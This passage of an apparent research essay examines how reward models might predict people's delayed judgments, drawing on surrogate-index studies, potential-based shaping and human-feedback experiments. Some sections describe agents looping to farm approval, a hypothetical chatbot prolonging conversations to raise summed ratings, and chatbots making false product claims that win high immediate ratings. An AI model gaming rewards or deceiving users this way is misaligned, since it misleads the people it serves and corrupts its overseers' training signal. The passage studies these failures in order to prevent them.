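A reward model may also do well only on data similar to its training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with reward models and then tested them on other datasets of human preferences. In one case, a student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the original kind of data but by only 0.52 on another dataset about harmless replies. In another case, the student did slightly worse than its supervisor. A method called ANCHOR, which keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before training, usually helped, but one student still did 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset. All of these datasets concern broadly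 similar judgments of helpfulness or harmlessness. A judgment made three months later could differ from a first impression by more than these datasets differ from each other.

The percentage of the gap recovered means little unless training on correct labels makes a real difference. The same study reports values of 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%. If the ceiling is only 0.1 percentage points above the supervisor, a student that beats the supervisor by 1.5 points would recover 1,500% of the gap.

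### From short texts to long ones

To make higher-level evaluations, a reward model trained on single replies has to evaluate much longer material. It may also have to extrapolate over time, since a project takes longer to finish than a reply. But short material can involve a long delay too, as it may take a year to find out whether a one-line recommendation was good.

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, tested language models as judges of answers about long documents. With documents under 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most judges did well, and one chose the better of two answers almost every time. At 4,000 tokens, roughly six pages, all four judges did worse than random guessing, choosing correctly less than 50% of the time. Some of this drop occurred because the judges often stopped giving their verdicts in the required format, rather than because they judged badly.

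The team then trained judges specifically for long documents. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 43.9 across all tasks, compared with 40.9 for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.5 for random choice. When choosing between two answers, the trained model was right 61% of the time on average, which is an improvement but still a poor basis for training another system.

Tang and colleagues made their training data by finding the passages that mattered for a question, having a strong model judge the answers using only those passages, and then putting the rest of the document back. This turns a reliable judgment of a short text into a label for a long one, which is what a developer of higher-level evaluations would like to do. However, it assumes that the rest of the text is irrelevant, which is false for conversations like those where users had Claude write message after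 message for them.

In *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), the answers themselves are long, averaging about 3,000 tokens. In most of the test, a reward model must pick the best of four answers. The table compares three models' scores on this test with their scores on two tests that use shorter texts.

| Reward model | RewardBench 1, short | RewardBench 2, short | Long-form RewardBench |
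|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.3 | 75.3 | 69.9 |

Answer length seems to have a modest effect here. On RewardBench 2, these models score only four to five points higher than on long answers, and the best model in the whole test, a small one with 3 billion parameters, scored 74.9 on both. The gap between the first and last columns is over 20 points, but RewardBench 1 is an easier test that asks for the better of two answers, so guessing alone scores 50%.

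Huang and colleagues also inserted single errors at different places in answers of different lengths. Judges that write out their verdicts were sensitive to both answer length and error position, while reward models that output only a number were less affected by length. But on mathematical reasoning, the best judge that could write out its thinking scored 90.2%, while most of the number-only models scored around 70%.

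These tests mostly measure whether a model can find what matters in a long text. They are weaker evidence of whether it judges the whole text as people do, because few of the labels came from people who had read the texts. The rankings in Tang and colleagues' test came from automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference answer. In Huang and colleagues' test, other language models chose the better answers, except in mathematics, where a program could check them.

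### Why success can mislead

A model could pass any of these tests because it had already learned the answer in earlier training. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that their models' training data included the hard test questions. Burns and colleagues raise the broader concern that language models learn from human-written text, which includes many careful judgments, so a few weak labels may only have to elicit a standard that appeared many times in that text.

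Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence of this in *Probing Preference Representations*. They trained a simple classifier to detect qualities such as correctness from a model's internal activity, leaving the model unchanged. The classifier identified correct answers 69% of the time with an ordinary Llama chatbot, and 70% and 73% of the time with two reward models built on the same model family, so reward training added little. The chatbot had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the concept came from pretraining alone.

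A model can probably predict how people will later judge television advice, because honesty and value for money are familiar ideas. We have less reason to expect it to predict how people will judge a year of research by a new kind of AI system, since nobody has written about that with hindsight. A model's success with familiar standards is only weak evidence that it can predict an unfamiliar one.

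A more serious problem is that different rules can fit the same training data. Suppose that a reward model was trained on customers' low ratings for rude replies and high ratings for correct answers that they could check. It may have learned to predict what the customer will say now, or what the customer would say on reflection. Both rules give the same scores in all these cases, but the first would give the false claim about the 8K television a high score and the second would give it a low one.

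Adding the customer's immediate rating of the false claim makes the problem worse, because that rating is high and favours the wrong rule. A developer could leave out cases where customers are likely to be mistaken, as the easy-to-hard experiments do. The remaining data would no longer favour the wrong rule, but would still not show which rule is right.

Burns and colleagues call the model that learns to predict the judge a *human simulator*. In their experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. But the supervisors were small language models, and the students' earlier training had not taught them how such models go wrong. The text that language models learn from is full of people's mistakes, so a capable model may find it easier to imitate a hurried customer than to imitate a small language model. Results with human judges could then be worse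 than these experiments suggest.

### A test for time itself

To test directly whether a model can predict later judgments, a developer would train it only on judgments made up to a certain delay and have it predict judgments at a longer delay. The developer would then wait for the actual judgments and compare them with the predictions.

For the shopping chatbot, the developer could ask customers to rate a chat when it ends, a day later and a week later. A model trained on these ratings would predict how customers will rate new chats after three months. The developer must store the predictions before any three-month ratings arrive and not adjust the model afterwards. Asking people repeatedly can change their answers, as it did for the participant who became sceptical of her chatbot's praise. A randomly chosen group should therefore give only the three-month rating, so the developer can check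 whether its answers differ from everyone else's.

The predictions need something to beat. The simplest rival is to repeat each customer's one-week rating. The developer also needs a ceiling, from a model that another group's three-month ratings have helped to train, because some of what happens in three months is unpredictable. For the television with an 80% chance of earning a 5 and a 20% chance of earning a 1, the best prediction, 4.2, has a mean squared error of

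0.8 × (5 − 4.2)² + 0.2 × (1 − 4.2)² = 2.56

No predictor can get an error below 2.56 without knowing which sets will fail, even though that looks high for a five-point scale. If every set still works after a week, repeating the one-week rating means predicting 5, with an error of 3.20. A model that predicts 4.8 has an error of 2.92, so it achieves (3.20 − 2.92)/(3.20 − 2.56), or 44%, of the possible improvement. As in Le and colleagues' experiments, this percentage is useful only if the best achievable error is clearly lower than the simple baseline's.

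The sample should include many chats that customers are likely to have misjudged. Otherwise early and late ratings may be too similar, as they were in the 2018 experiment, and a model that only predicts first impressions will look accurate. The false 8K claims can reveal this flaw, because such a model will still predict high ratings for them.

Work in another field suggests that the result is hard to predict. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes models that learned from imperfect labels of how cells change. They had some success under the conditions they were trained on, but their predictions collapsed when they were applied to a different time. Because the study concerned cells rather than customers, it can't tell us how well reward models would do. But it shows that a model that does well at familiar delays still needs to be tested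 at new ones.

Testing on old chats that already have later ratings would avoid the wait, but a language model's training data may include the outcome, for instance in a product review. Hase and colleagues recommend test data that is either private or newer than the model's training data, and the same precaution makes sense here.

The developer can also repeat the test over several leaps, from a day to a week, from a week to a month and from a month to three months. If the model does about equally well each time, it is more plausible that it will also work for delays modestly beyond three months. If its results get worse as the leaps get longer, as they did with difficulty, the developer has a reason to stop at the longest delay already checked. These tests cannot reveal problems that appear only after three months, such as a television's tendency to fail after two years.

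## When an early signal can stand in for a late outcome

Suppose a tutoring company has records of thousands of lessons, each giving the pupil's satisfaction at the end of the lesson and approval three months later. Satisfied pupils usually approve later too, so a model fitted to the records forecasts later approval well. The company wants to use the forecasts to choose between its current tutor and a new one.

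The model's accuracy on the old records doesn't make this safe. With past tutors, pupils were mostly satisfied because they had understood something, but a new tutor might satisfy them in some other way. The company can forecast later approval from satisfaction if the two are correlated, but to choose a tutor, it needs later approval to rise when the tutor raises satisfaction, which is a claim about cause and effect. Medical researchers and economists have worked on this problem for decades, because they often have to judge a drug or a job programme years before they can see the outcome.

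### Prentice's criterion

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that researchers use to estimate the effect of an action on a late outcome. In a cancer trial, for example, tumour shrinkage might stand in for survival. Some researchers accepted a measurement as a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter criterion, which requires that once we know the surrogate, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

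P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

Here A is the action, S is the early signal and Y is the late outcome. If the criterion holds, two equally satisfied pupils are equally likely to approve three months later, even if one was taught by the old tutor and the other by the new one.

The criterion fails if the action affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the signal, as when a cancer drug shrinks the tumour but also poisons the patient. It can also fail if a hidden cause affects both the signal and the outcome. For example, keen pupils tend to enjoy their lessons and to like the subject later, whoever teaches them. A pupil who enjoys a lesson is more likely to be keen if the tutor is dull than if the tutor is entertaining. So even among pupils who enjoyed the lesson, the choice of tutor helps predict whether they will like the subject later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation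 and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such hidden causes lead companies to overestimate long-term effects. At worst, short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

A signal can therefore be a surrogate for some actions and not for others. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

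### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals into one estimate of a late effect. Their method needs two datasets. The old data contain early signals and late outcomes, but needn't record what action each person received. The new data come from an experiment that assigns people to actions, ideally at random, and records their early signals, but not yet their late outcomes. The calculation has three steps:

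1. In the old data, fit a formula m(S) for the average late outcome of people with early signals S. This formula is the *surrogate index*.
2. Apply the formula to each person in the new experiment.
3. Average the results for each action and subtract.

estimated effect = average m(S) under the new action − average m(S) under the old action

To see why this can work, start with the average late outcome under action a, which nobody has observed yet:

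E[Y | a] = E[ E[Y | S, a] | a ] = E[ E[Y | S] | a ] = E[ m(S) | a ]

The first step averages the late outcome among people with the same early signals, then averages the results across signals. The second step drops the action from the inner average, which Prentice's criterion allows. The last step replaces the relation between S and Y in the new experiment with the one in the old data. This requires *comparability*, meaning that people with the same early signals have the same late outcomes in both datasets.

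The groups in the new experiment must also have been alike at the start, or the difference between them would not measure the action's effect. Random assignment meets this requirement. Researchers can make the other assumptions more plausible by including facts from before the action in the formula, such as a pupil's age or earlier marks.

However, Athey and colleagues prove that nobody can test these assumptions with the two datasets alone, because neither contains the action, the early signals and the late outcome for the same people. To check a surrogate index, someone has to run an experiment and wait for the late outcomes at least once.

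### A tutor that hands out answers

Suppose in the company's records, each extra point of satisfaction goes with 0.5 points of later approval. The new tutor hands out answers instead of explaining them, which raises satisfaction by 1 point, so the index predicts that later approval will rise by 0.5 points. But the pupils also learn less, which lowers later approval by 0.8 points, so the true effect is 0.5 − 0.8, or −0.3. The company would launch a tutor that pupils later like less than the old one. Checking the index against the old tutor's lessons would not have revealed the mistake, because its forecasts for those lessons are still accurate.

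With a single early signal and straight-line relations, the error is

predicted effect − true effect = (b_old − b_new) × ΔS − d

where ΔS is the change in the signal, b is how much later approval goes with each point of it, and d is the effect that bypasses the signal. For the answer-giving tutor, b is 0.5 in both datasets and d is −0.8, so the prediction is 0.8 points too high.

The formula also shows that the error caused by a change in b grows with the change in satisfaction. If b falls to 0.4 with the new tutor, a change of 0.1 points in satisfaction gives an error of just 0.01, but a change of 2 points gives an error of 0.2. Athey and colleagues similarly find that poor comparability causes little bias when the action barely affects the early signals. Training against a predicted evaluation pushes the signal as far as it can, so the error can become large.

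Adding a second signal, such as a quiz the next day, can help. Suppose each quiz mark goes with another 0.08 points of later approval. If the answer-giving tutor lowers quiz results by 10 marks, the index becomes 0.5 × 1 − 0.08 × 10, or −0.3, which is correct. If the quiz detects only half of the lost learning, the index is +0.1, which is closer to the truth but would still lead the company to launch the wrong tutor.

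Athey and colleagues make the same argument about advertisements. Clicks may predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Doctors once made this kind of mistake with a very plausible surrogate, the extra heartbeats that can follow a heart attack. In these beats, the heart contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the standard reasoning, that the extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to prevent sudden deaths.

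The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this on heart attack patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. It randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo. The table shows deaths in the encainide and flecainide part of the trial after an average of 10 months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
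| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

NEJM Journal Watch calls the difference in total deaths highly significant. It amounts to about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. The trial stopped both drugs in 1989. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of a third drug, ethmozine, also ended early because more patients died on it, although it too suppressed the extra beats.

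If the extra beats had been only a symptom of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have been useless but harmless. The additional deaths mean that the drugs also affected survival in some other way, which corresponds to d in the tutor example. The investigators still hadn't identified the mechanism when the final results came out. Extra beats could therefore be a very good warning sign in untreated patients even though their suppression was a very poor basis for choosing a drug.

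A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, had a similar result. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that in the sixth week, 2 of 24 patients on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But by then 9 of the 48 patients who started on the drug had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo, and the heart recordings could not include them. A company that surveys only its current users has a milder version of the same problem, because the most disappointed users may have left.

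### Job training, films and podcasts

The surrogate index worked much better when Athey and colleagues tested it on GAIN, a Californian job programme for people on welfare. A randomised trial from the late 1980s had followed participants for nine years, so the researchers could hide the late outcomes, predict them and check the predictions. They treated the Riverside site as the new experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. For the old data, they used 13,725 people at three other sites and removed the information about who had been in the programme.

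The late outcome was the average employment rate over all 36 quarters, which the programme had raised by 6.4 percentage points. The early signals were employment, earnings and welfare payments. The table compares the index with a simple estimate made by assuming that the early effect on employment will last.

| Quarters of early data | Simple estimate, points | Surrogate index, points |
|---|---|---|
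| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the simple estimate was nearly double that result because the programme's effect faded. The index did well, although the first six quarters make up a sixth of the 36-quarter average. Researchers also needed the nine-year data to establish that six quarters were enough. After one quarter, the index was wrong by more than 5 points even though its standard error was only 0.3, because a standard error doesn't account for false assumptions.

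Athey and colleagues had all the data, so they could also test the assumptions. Using six quarters of signals, they found no clear violation of Prentice's criterion, but the comparability assumption failed. The estimate was close anyway. Without assuming Prentice's criterion, they could only place the effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so they couldn't tell whether the programme helped.

Netflix has checked the method on many more experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 tests that randomly assigned members to existing or new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 new versions in all. The researchers used the first 14 days of a daily measure of behaviour to predict each new version's effect on the 63-day average of that measure.

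The index and the 63-day data led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have matched them that often. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average.

Of the versions the company would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none did significant harm. But the index identified only 65% of the versions that were worth launching. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because shorter tests let the company run more of them, and running about 53% more would make up for the versions the index missed.

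Both studies estimated the effects of actions that somebody had already chosen. At Spotify, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, used a long-term prediction to choose the actions. Spotify's existing system recommended the podcast that a user was most likely to try. The new one used the score

score = chance of trying the podcast × (1 + expected number of later days listening to it)

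where the later days fall within about two months. For example, a podcast with a 30% chance of a first listen and 2 expected return days scores 0.9, while one with a 10% chance and 14 return days scores 1.5. The existing system would recommend the first podcast and the new one the second.

To estimate return days, the team used data on people who discovered a podcast anywhere in the app. The estimate relies on a version of Prentice's criterion, namely that people who discover a podcast through a recommendation later listen as much as similar people who find it by searching.

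The team randomly assigned users in twelve markets to different recommendation methods, gave each user one recommendation, and followed them for 60 days. Among users for whom the choice of method made a difference, recommending by the long-term score increased minutes spent on the recommended podcast by 81% and days of listening to it by 32%. Fewer people tried the recommended podcast, so a company that looked only at first listens would have rejected the better system. The test was limited to candidates that editors had picked from Spotify's own exclusive podcasts, and the 81% counts only listening to the recommended podcast. A larger experiment also found improvements across the whole app.

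*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes another attempt to choose actions this way, where the actions were discounts for newspaper subscribers. Choosing discounts by short-term revenue did not detectably beat the newspaper's existing practice. Discounts chosen by a surrogate index did about as well as those chosen using actual revenue over 18 months, but that comparison had little statistical power.

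### Behaviour in place of an evaluation

None of these studies predicted what people would later think. The job programme's outcome was employment, which matters whether or not participants approve of the programme. Netflix and Spotify measured behaviour. Maystre and colleagues write about users' long-term satisfaction, but their model counts the days people listen, and someone can return to a podcast every day and still wish they had never started it.

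The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) argues that predictions of long-term value need support from desires users have expressed. It recommends asking people about their preferences and checking for regret with outside surveys. Spotify could have done some of this by asking each user on day 60 whether they were glad to have found the podcast. Without such answers, its experiment is strong evidence that a company can optimise users' later behaviour, but only indirect evidence that it can optimise their later evaluations.

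### How often the long-run effect reverses

Cases like the arrhythmia drugs seem to be rare in ordinary product testing. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and that published work exaggerates reversals because they are more interesting. Microsoft, for instance, could not find an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

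But they also identified kinds of change where reversals are more common, including changes to content quality. For a randomly chosen group of users, Facebook switched off rules that demoted clickbait and similar low-quality content. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more views of content, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

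A chatbot that learns to make false claims about televisions is more like the clickbait case than like an ordinary change to a website, so the low overall rate of reversals isn't very reassuring. There is also little long-run evidence on harmful changes, because platforms usually stop experiments whose early results look bad.

### Using early signals to train a reward model

The tutor example suggests that a developer should predict later approval from several early signals, not just the end-of-chat rating. A chatbot's developer could also record whether users ask the same question again or return the product. But Sigerson and colleagues found that complicated indices often do no better than the short-run version of the outcome. An extra signal is worth adding if it detects a harm that the others miss, as the quiz did, but more measures of how pleasant the chat was would not detect a false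 claim about a television.

A reward model has an advantage over an index because its inputs include the chatbot's reply as well as the early signals. If some of the late evaluations in its training data concern tutors that hand out answers, it can learn that pupils later dislike this, even if satisfaction doesn't meet Prentice's criterion. But if every late evaluation came from lessons by tutors that explained things, the model has to extrapolate to predict how pupils will feel about being handed answers.

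The developer has to refit the relation between the early signal and the late outcome when the policy changes. One workshop participant described how a platform might find that people who are active on day 7 are also active on day 60, and then start sending everyone a notification every 7 days. This would raise activity on day 7, but that activity would no longer predict activity on day 60. Netflix considered this problem when it built a new measure from past experiments. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the team evaluated the measure on 123 tests chosen because they resembled the tests it planned to run.

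Whether a reward model is safe for choosing a policy needs a test of its own. The developer would randomly assign users to the old or the new policy, store the predicted difference in later approval, and ask both groups for their evaluations after three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

n = 16σ²/δ²

evaluations, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. If σ is 1 point, detecting the tutor's loss of 0.3 points takes about 180 answers per group. Detecting a loss of 0.05 points would take 6,400. The developer should also try to reach people who have stopped using the product, for the reason the lorcainide trial illustrates.

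One such experiment can expose a bad index, but learning a new index from experiments alone takes many more. Sigerson and colleagues note that a company needs at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components, and few companies have enough. Small experiments can also mislead. If one group happens to have more cheerful people, its early and late ratings will both be higher, so the two will seem related even when the policies are identical. The developer can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

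Unlike a single dose in a drug trial, a policy also keeps acting after the early measurements. A pupil may use the new tutor every week for three months, and harm from lessons in the third month cannot appear in satisfaction ratings from the first week. Sigerson and colleagues list permanent changes of this kind among the unsolved problems. The follow-up experiment should therefore keep each user on the same policy for all three months, even if the developer has a newer one ready to launch.

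## Whether immediate feedback scores the step or its consequences

A parent watches the first of several lessons and clicks "good". The parent may mean that the lesson itself was good, or that they expect it to lead to good exam results. The tutoring company records the same click in both cases, but a model needs to be trained differently on each, because the second kind of click already includes a forecast of the later lessons.

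Suppose a tutor has three lessons before an exam and can start with either a diagnostic test or a game. The test is dull, but it reveals the pupil's weak topics. The second lesson then covers them so well that the third adds nothing. If the tutor starts with the game, the second lesson repeats what the pupil already knows, and the tutor discovers the weak topics only in the third. The table gives two ways of scoring each lesson in exam marks.

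| What the parent scores | Opening | Lesson 1 | Lesson 2 | Lesson 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks this lesson adds | Test | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Marks this lesson adds | Game | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Marks expected from this lesson onwards | Test | 8 | 7 | 0 | 15 |
| Marks expected from this lesson onwards | Game | 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 |

The test is the better opening, by 8 marks to the game's 7. If the parent scores only what each lesson adds, the scores are rewards and the company has to sum them, because the game scores higher on the first lesson alone, by 2 to 1.

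If the parent scores what they expect from each lesson onwards, the scores are action-values. The first lesson's scores now give the right answer by themselves, 8 to 7, and the sum gives the wrong one, 15 to 17. Writing r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the marks each lesson adds,

sum of action-values = r₁ + 2r₂ + 3r₃

so the sum counts the second lesson's marks twice and the third lesson's three times. It favours whatever pays off late.

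The parent could also compare each lesson with what they expected of this tutor. If the tutor opens with the test and the game equally often, the parent expects 7.5 marks on average, so the test scores +0.5 and the game −0.5. Each score is the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same situation, counting later consequences. Once the tutor has chosen an opening, the remaining lessons go as expected and score 0. The test therefore scores higher than the game whether or not the company sums these scores.

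### Feedback that leaves the best policy unchanged

It is no accident that advantages survive summing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked when a designer can add extra rewards along the way, such as praise for progress, without changing which policy is best. Their answer, *potential-based shaping*, gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward of each step:

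new reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the situation after the step. With γ = 1, the additions over three steps are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials between the first and last states cancel. If the potential is 0 once the task is over, every plan that starts in s₀ has −Φ(s₀) added to its total, so the ranking of plans stays the same. An agent also can't collect extra reward by going in circles, since a loop ends at the potential where it began. Ng and colleagues proved that no other kind of addition is safe in every environment, although others can be harmless in some.

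Using a situation's value as its potential gives the advantage. Opening with the test adds 1 mark and leads from a start worth 7.5 to a situation worth 7, so its advantage is 1 + 7 − 7.5 = +0.5. The game's advantage is 2 + 5 − 7.5 = −0.5. A parent who gives action-values adds the 7 or the 5 but never subtracts the 7.5, which is why the sum is wrong.

### When people praise more than they punish

The arithmetic assumes that people's scores are exact, but real trainers score much less precisely. In 2009 Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, a method for training an agent with keypresses that mean approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict the approval each action will get, then takes the action with the highest prediction. This is *myopic training*, in which each step is reinforced only by its own score and not by what follows. The agent can still behave sensibly over many steps if the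 trainer considers each action's later consequences before pressing the key.

Three years later, Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested what happens when an agent sums the predicted approval instead. They had noticed that earlier projects all discounted future feedback unusually heavily, apparently without anyone remarking on it. They suspected this was because people tend to give more positive than negative feedback. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had done so, and the remaining one gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers had trained Tetris-playing agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

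Generous feedback is a problem if the task ends when the agent reaches its goal, because the praise ends too. Suppose an agent can walk in a circle that earns 0.5 points of approval per step, or go straight to a goal 19 steps away and earn 1 point per step. The returns depend on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Circling forever | Going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17.4 |
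| 1 | Unlimited | 19 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 or higher, the agent gets a higher return by never reaching the goal, even though the trainer approves of each step towards it twice as much as other steps. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem.

Their first test used models of 19 people's feedback on mountain car, a task where a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The agent got the worst possible score under all 19 models with a discount factor of 1, and under 18 with 0.99. As the discount factor rose, the agent collected more predicted approval and did worse at the task. But these people had trained a myopic agent, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one.

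In the second test, 42 people recruited online each trained an agent live to cross a small maze. Each agent used one of five discount factors, and success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The groups had only seven to ten people, but the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006). The researchers searched each person's feedback model for loops that earned net approval, and found at least one in 35 of the 42.

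These experiments are good evidence against summing raw human feedback in tasks that end. They are weaker evidence that people were forecasting consequences, because people who pressed the approval key too often would cause the same failure even if they were scoring only the latest step.

The follow-up, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, suggests that habit was responsible. Knox and Stone sent the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so the task never ended and the agent could keep receiving praise. In an endless task with discount factor γ, an extra c points per step adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so generous feedback no longer gives the agent a reason to delay reaching the goal. With this change, agents with γ = 0.99 learned the maze about as well as myopic ones.

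The far-sighted agents had also learned something more general. When the researchers blocked the route that successfully trained agents had learned, 9 of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal, but none of those with discount factors of 0 or 0.7 did. Of the 19 far-sighted agents, 18 also reached the goal from all ten cells that were off the usual route. A myopic agent learns which moves the trainer likes. If an agent sums feedback, it can learn where the trainer wants it to go and may then find routes that the trainer didn't know, which is the benefit described in premise 5.

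The repair depended on the maze being tiny, though. The agent recalculated the value of all 30 cells forty times per step, which is impossible in a realistic task. When it planned mainly from nearby cells instead, it took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70. The researchers think praise raised the values of familiar cells while those of distant cells stayed at 0, so the agent kept returning to the familiar ones.

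A chatbot trained to maximize the sum of its users' approval ratings over a whole conversation could have a similar incentive to prolong the conversation. Standard RLHF avoids this because it scores one reply at a time and doesn't pass later ratings back to earlier replies.

### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

If a tutor has been opening with a game half the time, the parent gives +0.5 when the tutor opens with the test. Once the tutor always opens with the test, the parent expects 8 marks and gives the same choice 0. So if people score actions by their advantage, their feedback should depend on how the learner has been behaving.

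MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that whether people gave positive or negative feedback on a decision depended partly on the learner's current policy. Their training method, COACH, treats each piece of feedback as an advantage and uses it directly to make the action more or less likely. They used COACH to teach behaviours to a physical robot.

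A reward model has trouble with such feedback because it is trained on old judgments. A customer who has only used evasive chatbots may be delighted by an honest answer, then take honesty for granted a year later. A model trained on the early ratings would overpredict the later ones, even though the answer is just as good. The ranking of answers may stay the same, since lower expectations raise all the scores together, but only if the developer compares ratings from the same period.

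### Preferences that express regret

RLHF mostly collects comparisons rather than keypresses, but the same ambiguity arises. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose between two clips by the total reward within each clip. Suppose a robot is six steps from its goal and loses one point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so under this assumption people would choose each half the time, but almost anyone would choose the clip where the robot moves towards the goal.

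*Regret* is how much worse the behaviour in a clip is than the best the robot could have done from the same starting point. The first robot will need six steps in total, the minimum, so its regret is 0. The second has used two steps and is now eight steps from the goal, for a total of ten, so its regret is 4. If the formula uses the difference in regret instead of the reward, the predicted chance of preferring the first clip is 98%.

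*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when people choose by regret but a developer assumes they choose by reward. The resulting "reward model" approximates the optimal advantage. Summing it as if it were reward is mostly harmless, for the same reason potential-based shaping is, but the paper recommends the simpler approach of taking the highest-scoring action.

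The remaining harm comes from the zero point of the scores. If all clips are equally long, adding 0.1 to the score of every step doesn't change the predictions of which clip people will choose. But it does change how a policy can maximize its total score when it can decide how long to continue. Adding 0.1 per step favors taking longer, while subtracting 0.1 favors finishing early, perhaps badly.

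A developer can also try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), showed people the quantities that a preference model assumes they base their choices on, trained them to apply the model, or reworded the question. All three moved people's choices towards the intended model. For delayed evaluation, the simplest version would be to ask two separate questions, "How good was this reply?" and "How well do you think this will turn out?" Asking separately would not improve people's forecasts, but the developer would know whether an answer contains one.

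### Reward models as value functions

Even a reward model trained on judgments of finished replies can learn to predict its final score from a partial reply. A reward model reads a reply one token at a time and could output a score after each token. The usual training uses only the last score, so the earlier ones are mostly noise. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trains the score after each token to equal the expected final score, given the text so far, which makes every intermediate score a value. The method adds two penalties to the usual training, one for the difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and one for the difference between each intermediate score and the score after the next token.

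Nikulkov tested the method by having reward models pick the better of two replies when given only half of each. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 60.1% correct to 88.9%, and its accuracy on complete replies stayed at about 93.5%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters improved only from 52.3% to 57.6%, so the method seems to require a capable model.

In one example, the reply lists Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 where 8 should be. The score drops sharply at the mistake, then partly recovers as the following numbers turn out right. The change in score from one token to the next shows how much that token helped or hurt, and all the changes add up to the final score. Rewards for individual tokens should therefore be these changes, because adding up the scores would count the later tokens repeatedly, as with the parent's forecasts.

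Reinforcement learning often involves training a separate value model to estimate how well a half-finished reply will turn out. Nikulkov used one model in place of two, which cut peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19% without lowering the quality of the resulting language model.

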